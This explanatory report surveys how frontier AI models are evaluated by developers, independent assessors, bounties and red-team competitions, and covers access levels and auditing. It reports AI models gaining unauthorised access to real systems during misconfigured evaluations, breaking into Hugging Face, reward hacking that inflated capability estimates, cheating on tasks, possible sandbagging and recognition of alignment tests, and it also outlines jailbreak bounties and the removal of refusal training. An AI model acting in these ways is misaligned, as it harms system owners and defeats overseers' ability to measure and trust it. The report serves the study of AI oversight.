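# Outside evaluation, bounties and attack competitions as ways to map what an AI model can do

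## What is tested, and who can test it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The companies test each model to learn what it could help a person do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards work. Hired firms, government institutes, non-profit research groups, and crowds of people competing for prizes also test these models. People disagree about how much of the testing each should do.

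### A product without a list of functions

A tester can check payroll software by listing the functions in its specification, feeding each one ordinary and odd inputs, and comparing the results with what the specification requires. A language model has no such list, because its abilities come from training on vast amounts of text and nobody designs them one by one. It also accepts any text as input, and its answer can change with the wording, the language, or something earlier in the conversation. Testing a model on ten chemistry questions therefore shows little beyond how it handles those ten questions in that wording.

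OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators used to type in a question and grade the reply, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. Results therefore also depend partly on the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model that let it carry out a task. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness preserved the relevant context as the work grew longer.

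*Elicitation* means getting the strongest performance a model can give on a task, and it can take a lot of computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute raised the budget in its hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to report such a score as a lower bound. By the same logic, failure on a small budget is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

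### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Tests of AI models measure three things that are easily confused. *Capability* is what the model can do at its best. *Tendency*, often called "propensity" in the literature, is what the model does when nobody is pushing it hard in either direction. *Safeguard strength* is how much effort it takes to get past the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. Tendency and safeguards overlap, because refusal training works by changing what the model tends to do.

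Developers themselves differ on what evaluations should cover. OpenAI's playbook covers claims about capability, claims about safeguards and comparisons between models, and excludes tendency in a footnote. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of tendency rather than of any specific capability. By this definition, it measures whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. So "it did well on its safety evaluations" can mean quite different things at different companies.

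Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the results of different tests separately. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported that a single attempt had a 5.7 per cent chance of breaking the safeguards meant to stop Google's Gemini 4 Neon from helping with chemical weapons. In a separate test, the model cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs on ordinary tasks. Neither figure measures how much chemistry the model knows.

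An invented case makes the difference concrete. A tester puts a hazardous chemistry question to a model and already knows the right answer.

| What happens | Capability | Tendency | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a plain request in a chat window | No evidence either way | It declined this wording, once | They held against one unskilled attempt |
| The model answers correctly after days of work with a purpose-built harness | It can do this | Little evidence, since few users behave this way | They failed against an attacker with that much time |
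| The model answers at once, and wrongly | Not shown, but not ruled out | It was willing to help | They failed, though the answer was useless |

A wrong answer is the hardest result to interpret. The model may not know the chemistry, or it may have needed a search tool and more time. It may also have underperformed strategically, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it understand that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of the ability. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples, so the scores are somewhat less reassuring.

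Correct answers can also overstate what a model can do. METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, scoring through a shortcut without doing the intended work. With those successes removed, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

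Evaluators often switch safeguards off to measure capability. Such a test can't show whether the safeguards work, but it can show how a model tends to behave, even when nobody set out to study that. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the models had kept their safety training. Anthropic attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

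In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading any safety evaluation like a laboratory paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. The table applies this approach to one transcript.

### From the inside to the outside

In *first-party evaluation*, the developer tests its own model. In *second-party evaluation*, the developer contracts someone else to test it, and in *third-party evaluation*, someone independent of the developer does the testing. Real organisations fit these labels loosely.

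Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is internal and made up of employees. On its *Frontier Red Team* page, Anthropic describes the team's purpose as understanding "the full extent" of current capabilities, a phrase that can mean several things. Contracted testers such as Irregular, Anthropic's partner in the evaluations that went wrong, are a step further removed from the company.

Accenture, the consulting firm, is harder to classify. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture to put evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture among its evaluators and says that evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. One contract need not make a large firm dependent on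 a client, but it does make Accenture a second party on the definition used here, whatever the announcement calls it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed out that somebody has to pay for outside audits, and named the audited company, large firms in the industry and taxpayers as candidates.

Government institutes avoid that problem. The UK AI Security Institute holds that independent evaluations can give a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, but that the science is too young for them to certify a system as safe. METR, a non-profit, ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Anthropic has since begun giving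 a METR team what it calls "employee-like access".

Outsiders' access varies a good deal. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would work as "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that some critics thought the terms much narrower than the company had promised. Apollo's assessors, for example, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without pre-approval. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

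Members of the public are the most independent testers. Gray Swan counts 19 public competitions and 8.5 million conversations in which people tried to make models misbehave. Independence and access are separate, and testers with more of one tend to have less of the other. An employee can often see the training records but answers to the company, while a member of the public answers to nobody and usually sees little more than a text box.

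### Red teaming, bounties and competitions

Most of these groups do some *red teaming*, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. It later spread to computer and airport security. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the "early efforts" of a developer's researchers to attack language models by hand, both to measure harmful outputs and to reduce them through training.

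Red teaming is still loosely defined. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes a lack of consensus on its scope, structure and assessment criteria, and a worry that some of it is done for show. Many exercises also concentrate on the model and neglect the product built around it. A company that says it red-teamed its model may have had two people spend an afternoon on it, or hundreds spend months.

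A *bounty* is a standing or timed offer of money for a stated kind of finding. Several developers now run bounties for a *universal jailbreak*, a single reusable attack that defeats safeguards across many requests. An *elicitation bounty* is a prize for getting the best performance out of AI on a task, so it provides evidence about capability, not safeguards.

In an *attack competition*, many people try to make models fail at set tasks within a fixed period, for prizes. The main figure reported is usually the *attack success rate*, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. This rate means little without the counting rules, because an attempt might be a single message or a long conversation. A test that finds no failure has a *null result*.

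### From bug bounties to DEF CON

AI bounties are modelled on those in computer security, where companies pay outsiders who report software bugs. The payment gives the finder a legal alternative to publishing or selling the bug. In April 2020 Brundage and colleagues, a large group from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, proposed extending the idea to AI. They thought people outside a company had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems in its systems, and no formal process for doing so. Journalists and civil society organisations had been filling the gap. They recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", and argued that users who could be paid for reporting a problem might take it to the developer before the press.

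They acknowledged that somebody would have to set prices for faults of different severity, judge the submissions, decide when to disclose a problem, and avoid rewarding the wrong kind of work. Security researchers had norms for handling a newly found vulnerability, often giving the vendor a fixed period to respond before the finder goes public, but AI had no comparable norms. A fault in a model, unlike most software bugs, may also have no fix. They thought a bounty could still be worth paying in such cases, because accurate documentation helps users. They did not think bounties could establish that a system was safe, partly because there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance.

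A larger crowd tested models in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. KQED reported that the organisers wanted a much broader group of people to do the red teaming that companies do internally. A points board offered contestants 20 points for getting a model to produce false claims about a historical political figure or event, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a particular group. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* records 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, an average of 9.4 messages per conversation. The participants included 220 students from 18 states.

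OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes findings that the event covered 21 topics and eight models. Spread evenly, the conversations come to only about 104 for each pairing of a topic with a model. A points board rewards reaching a failure once, so it can establish that a failure exists but not how often ordinary users would meet it.

The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) presented the event as a prototype for later ones and as proof that external red teaming could work for AI at scale. CyberScoop was more sceptical, noting that no industry existed to run such tests at scale and that the discipline had few standards. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the organisers of a follow-up at DEF CON asked for flaws that were missing from the model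 card, the developer's description of what the model is supposed to do, rather than one-off jailbreaks. They defined a *flaw* as a condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other harm, and demonstrating one takes more than a single embarrassing transcript.

### Three positions

Three views of who should do the testing have grown out of this history. In the first, the developer's own teams do the main assessment and outsiders supplement it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes internal teams assessing first capabilities and then mitigations, with third parties brought in "where appropriate" to confirm claims or add expertise. Supporters of the second view, independent evaluation, want outsiders to have much more access, including to internal models, reasoning records and staff, and the freedom to reach their own conclusions. Supporters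 of the third want many different people to test models, through competitions and bounties that anyone can enter.

Few people hold only one of these views, and the companies combine all three. The disagreement is over which kind of testing deserves the most weight, and much of it depends on questions of fact, such as whether outsiders find things that in-house teams miss. Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method find jailbreaks as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty do together, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* declared the goal met in October 2026. If that result holds more widely, the case for crowds is weaker. It is also unclear what competition success rates measure, how much of a model's behaviour any of these methods has covered, and what anyone can conclude when a test finds nothing.

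People also disagree about when to test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training because "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes him. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

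## The case for testing led by the developer

Supporters of developer-led testing think the company that builds a model should make the main assessment of its dangers, and that outsiders should check that assessment or add to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes its member companies' practices, states that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. Companies use similar wording in their safety frameworks, the public documents that set out what they test for and how they will respond. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise of testing by external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", conditions that in practice each company judges for itself.

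One argument for testing led by the developer is that the developer is responsible for the model's safety. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility", even when outsiders also evaluate them. Giving developers the leading role also has support outside the companies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop where some participants wanted developers to be responsible for producing a baseline account of the risks, which outsiders could then validate, challenge or extend.

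### What the developer has

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Whoever holds them can retrain the model as well as prompt it. OpenAI relied heavily on this advantage before August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download. Refusal training offers little protection in such a release, because users can train the refusals away.

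Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and used the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They produced a version that almost never refused, then trained it further in biology and on hacking exercises. The resulting model scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on one of four biology tests and below it on the other three. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

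An outside group would have struggled to do this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the work needed infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs", so the company asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the work. Anyone could retrain gpt-oss once the weights were public, but by then OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model.

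Developers can also start earlier than most outside evaluators, who have had to work through an external connection shortly before release. A developer can test *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved during training, and compare them with the training records. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that outsiders need the access employees have. A supporter of developer-led testing could use the same point to argue for relying on employees, who are there from the start, although they didn't prevent the incident either.

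Developers also know which prompts, tools and settings suit their own model. Comparisons with outside teams can test how much this knowledge adds to a score.

The last advantage is containment. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their method and kept the retrained models to themselves. Giving a model without safeguards to an outside tester adds another place where something can go wrong. OpenAI (2026) described incidents that occurred at two outside testers in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access during hacking exercises, and found 19 events in which they exceeded the permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. At Irregular, a misconfigured test environment, like the one in Anthropic's incidents, let an OpenAI model exploit a real website as if it were part of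 the exercise.

But the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own internal testing, so the incidents are only weak evidence for keeping tests in-house. They are good evidence that containment should improve wherever models are tested.

### What outsiders are for

The Frontier Model Forum describes two stages of assessment that internal teams carry out. In the *capability assessment*, the team checks whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to help substantially with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards. In the *mitigation assessment*, the team then checks whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute to either stage in three ways.

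*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. Outsiders may rerun the tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or check whether the results support the conclusion. At the capability stage, a reviewer might check whether a set of laboratory questions covers the steps that experts consider the main obstacles to making a biological weapon. At the mitigation stage, a reviewer might ask whether the evidence shows that refusal training reduces harmful answers enough. The outside review of gpt-oss was a confirmation exercise in which OpenAI shared its results and details of its training method over several weeks and collected recommendations.

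*Robustness* means testing the same claim by a different method that the outsider chooses. METR did this for capability when it measured GPT-5's time horizon with its own tasks. For safeguards, testers usually attack them with techniques a criminal might use. The Forum concedes that such attacks often show that training made only "shallow modifications" and left the harmful capability within reach. It also accepts that the developer's own employees can do this kind of open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent.

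*Supplementation* means giving the developer expertise or staff it lacks. Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version that would answer harmful requests. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI used the scores in its own assessment, so the panel added expertise without making the assessment much more independent.

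The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, and that developers can add robustness testing as the model gets closer. This reserves scarce outside effort for the models where it matters most. But the developer's own tests normally establish how close the model is, so an in-house team that underestimates a model will also tend to order too little outside testing.

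### Which tests suit which testers

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues offer a more selective approach in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, asking who should design each test. Designing a test differs somewhat from running it, though they acknowledge that the line can blur. They list eight criteria, although they say there are nine. A decision-maker first uses the criteria to identify who is capable of developing a given test, then asks which of them would be quickest, which are independent enough given the stakes, and whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work.

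The table applies the eight criteria to two tests. The first, Thurnherr and colleagues' own example, checks whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. They give no example on social bias, so the second test, in the right-hand column, is invented. It checks whether a model rates a job application differently when only the applicant's name changes.

| Criterion | Biological weapon instructions | Bias in rating job applications |
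|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Rare, and partly inside government | Research on discrimination, and knowledge of local names and languages |
| Sensitive information | May require classified material | None |
| Urgency | High if no adequate test exists | Harm could be immediate, but methods already exist |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | The public would bear most of the harm, so public accountability matters | Applicants bear the harm, and a bad result embarrasses the developer |
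| Access to the model | Extensive, especially if the weights will be public | A text box is enough |
| Cost | Probably high | Low |
| Technical skill | Advanced elicitation | Careful design and basic statistics |
| Ease of checking the test | Hard, because details must stay secret | Easy, because anyone can repeat it |

Thurnherr and colleagues would have government institutes and related public bodies run the biology test. The stakes call for a publicly accountable tester, and although the developer has advantages in access and skill, it can share its access. For a milder biology test, which uses only unclassified information and measures how much a model helps people, they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

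The criteria favor having outsiders, preferably many, test for social bias. A team in one country will tend to test the names and stereotypes it knows, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a survey of the field by Reuel and colleagues that found people from the Global South consistently underrepresented as evaluators. But the developer has the advantage in testing how a hiring product treats real applicants, because it holds the usage records.

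By these criteria, the case for testing led by the developer is strongest when a test needs deep access and expensive training but outsiders can still check the result. The gpt-oss study fits that description well, but many tests don't.

### The conflict of interest

The main objection to developer-led testing is that the company that gains from a release also chooses the tests, how much effort to put into them and what to publish. This matters even if nobody falsifies anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) likens AI companies evaluating themselves to companies auditing their own accounts and drug companies approving their own products.

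The drug comparison partly supports testing led by the developer, since drug companies run their own trials and a regulator judges the results. AI testing could work the same way. But a drug company that runs a weak trial risks failing to show that its product works, whereas an AI company that makes a weak search for dangerous abilities gets a reassuring result. The AI company therefore has less incentive to search thoroughly, and low effort is also harder to detect in its case.

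Defenders of developer-led testing can fairly point out that outsiders have conflicts of interest too. Thurnherr and colleagues note that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to please them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the findings, but the findings could still affect who gets the next contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds political and ideological conflicts to the financial ones, and recommends making companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. Still, a developer's bias always favours its own product, and several outsiders with different funders are less likely to share a bias.

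Companies also reply that they publish their frameworks. Stating thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to move them quietly after an awkward result. But the company still writes the thresholds, can revise them, and judges whether a model has crossed one. Legislators have begun to address part of this problem. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Such an audit could still find that a company had faithfully followed a weak framework.

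Liability also gives developers a reason to look for dangers before release, if they expect to pay for the harm their models do. This incentive works best for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to afford, and poorly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or where nobody can prove which model helped. Liability can also discourage companies from looking for dangers, because a documented danger is evidence in a later lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues list legal exposure among the reasons a developer may hesitate to let evaluators in.

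The remaining reply is to let outsiders review selected claims, but the company still controls much of what readers see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that this had happened. Readers therefore had a useful second opinion from someone who had seen the evidence, but they couldn't check it.

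Without such a review, readers depend on the company's candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz praised the company for disclosing alarming things it had no obligation to disclose, but added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

### When outsiders checked

In most of the recent cases, outsiders accept the company's conclusion but criticize the argument for it. By OpenAI's own account, the gpt-oss review fits this pattern. The assessors' recommendations changed the final retraining process. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the retrained model performed about as well as o3. This agreed with OpenAI's in-house result.

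In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have thought the chance was 1 per cent or 49 per cent.

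Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it received only summaries of them. It also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it.

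METR judged the evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but redacted nothing. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that by October Anthropic had given up that right for the METR team working inside the company.

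METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed and suspected there was more. It also worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR again said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

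These two reviews give some support to the case for developer-led testing, since a critical outsider accepted the in-house team's conclusion. But METR's confidence came partly from what happened after release, which a company can't know when deciding whether to release a model. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the February report.

Outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's safety argument even with little help from the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Google DeepMind argued that such harm would require both basic awareness of its situation and stealth equal to that of the best humans,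 and that Gemini lacked at least one. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

The reviewers replied that severe harm sometimes needs no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in losses, but the CrowdStrike crash is enough to cast doubt on the premise. Neither example shows that Gemini was dangerous, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had used the argument in deciding to deploy it.

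The most consequential disagreement so far came in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A framework can restrain a company only if someone notices when a model reaches the framework's thresholds, and when the developer leads the testing, the company is responsible for noticing.

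## The case for independent evaluators with deep access

Supporters of independent evaluation don't want to leave that noticing to the company. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who doesn't profit from a model should check the developer's claims about its safety.
2. Public information isn't enough to check those claims.
3. So a qualified outsider needs secure access to what the company keeps private.

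Anthropic now publicly accepts roughly this argument, and OpenAI has made a similar pledge. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how deep the access should go, who pays, and what happens if a company changes its mind.

### From public claims to private evidence

An outside evaluator can also profit from the company it evaluates. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Being outside the company is therefore not enough to satisfy the first premise, and much of the argument over evaluators such as METR is about whether they satisfy it.

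A recent case supports the second premise. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up.

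*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other things that a checker would want but published reports leave out: the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more widely, and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. But companies can't simply publish everything. Anthropic points out that some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

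The third premise depends on what the private material can show. Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a finished model just before release misses important risks. A company may use a model internally long before the public sees it, and a badly behaved model could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the monitors and procedures around the model. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

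Outside evaluators can't answer some safety questions just by typing prompts into a text box. Alexander Meinke of Apollo asks whether the AI ever actively tried to undermine its own safety training. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* that Meinke thinks the answer should be a plain no, but outsiders currently have to trust the companies to look carefully and report truthfully. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, would compare checkpoints to find out when a worrying behaviour began and examine the training exercises that may have rewarded it.

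In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

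This objection weakens the claim that the public can rely on the evaluator's verdict, though private access remains just as useful because evaluators without settled methods probably need more raw evidence. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain, so readers had to trust METR's judgement where it mattered most.

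### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and assessment of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is never released to customers. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they know the subject but also have a stake in the proposal.

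The paper proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). They describe how much confidence an audit deserves, which is separate from how safe the company is. An audit at the highest level could conclude with high confidence that a company is dangerous.

An invented claim shows how the levels differ. Suppose a company says that it monitors every AI agent working on its internal systems.

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit, mostly of one system, that relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor could plant misbehaviour in sample records and count how often the monitor catches it. The auditor would largely have to take the company's word that no agents run outside the monitor.
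- **AAL-2** adds private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company more broadly. The auditor could interview engineers and compare the monitor's records with the records of how the company allocates its computers.
- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted. The auditor would want to test the allocation records themselves.
- **AAL-4** is continuous verification that holds up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. It would have to rule out a significant group of agents running on computers that the company had hidden.

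The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice and proposes it as a baseline for advanced AI generally. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons, and the paper recommends that companies and funders pay for pilots.

Something close to the invented AAL-1 test has already happened. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which is fairly good evidence that short visits with unusual access are worthwhile, although neither could establish how many vulnerabilities were left.

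Audits also go out of date. A company may change a model, its tools or its safeguards within days of an audit, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding state its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report partly to address this problem. The report assesses companies instead of single models, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not there is a new release. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

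### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator's access can range from a login to a chat interface to a desk in the company's office. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

An evaluator with no access before release must test the public product like any other customer. The product's safeguards may keep the evaluator from seeing what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics. By the time the evaluator finds a dangerous capability, users already have access to it.

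With *black-box access*, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. The company can make this access more powerful by supplying a version that doesn't refuse and switching off the surrounding filters. The written reasoning helps the evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back.

*Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of giving the correct one-token answer to a hazardous question. A black-box tester has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of seeing that answer at least once in n attempts, so reaching 95 per cent takes 149 attempts. A grey-box tester can read the 2 per cent from a single response. Most real answers are longer than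 one token, but the example shows why Charnock and colleagues expect this access to make measurements less noisy.

*White-box access* lets the evaluator retrain the model and examine all of its internal activity. The evaluator could then train away the refusals, as OpenAI's own staff did with gpt-oss, to see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

Information can matter as much as access to the model. An evaluator who knows the training data, the safeguards and the results of internal tests can look for gaps in what the company has already tried. Without that background, the evaluator may repeat the company's work, and may not know whether a reported score came from the released model or a specially trained variant.

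Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. They link each level to a phrase in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can support | When it might suit | Phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Basic assurance, and finding some vulnerabilities | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | "Best practice" |
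| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | More targeted tests and stronger elicitation | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

The last column is their own reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change. On that reading, a company could call it "appropriate" to give evaluators a text box and minimal information, at least for a modest release.

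The agreements of late 2026 span more than one row of the table. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the access that OpenAI's four assessors will receive. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can question checkpoints from the run, read training and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Questioning a checkpoint needs only black-box access, but the training records go far beyond minimal information. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse those workings directly.

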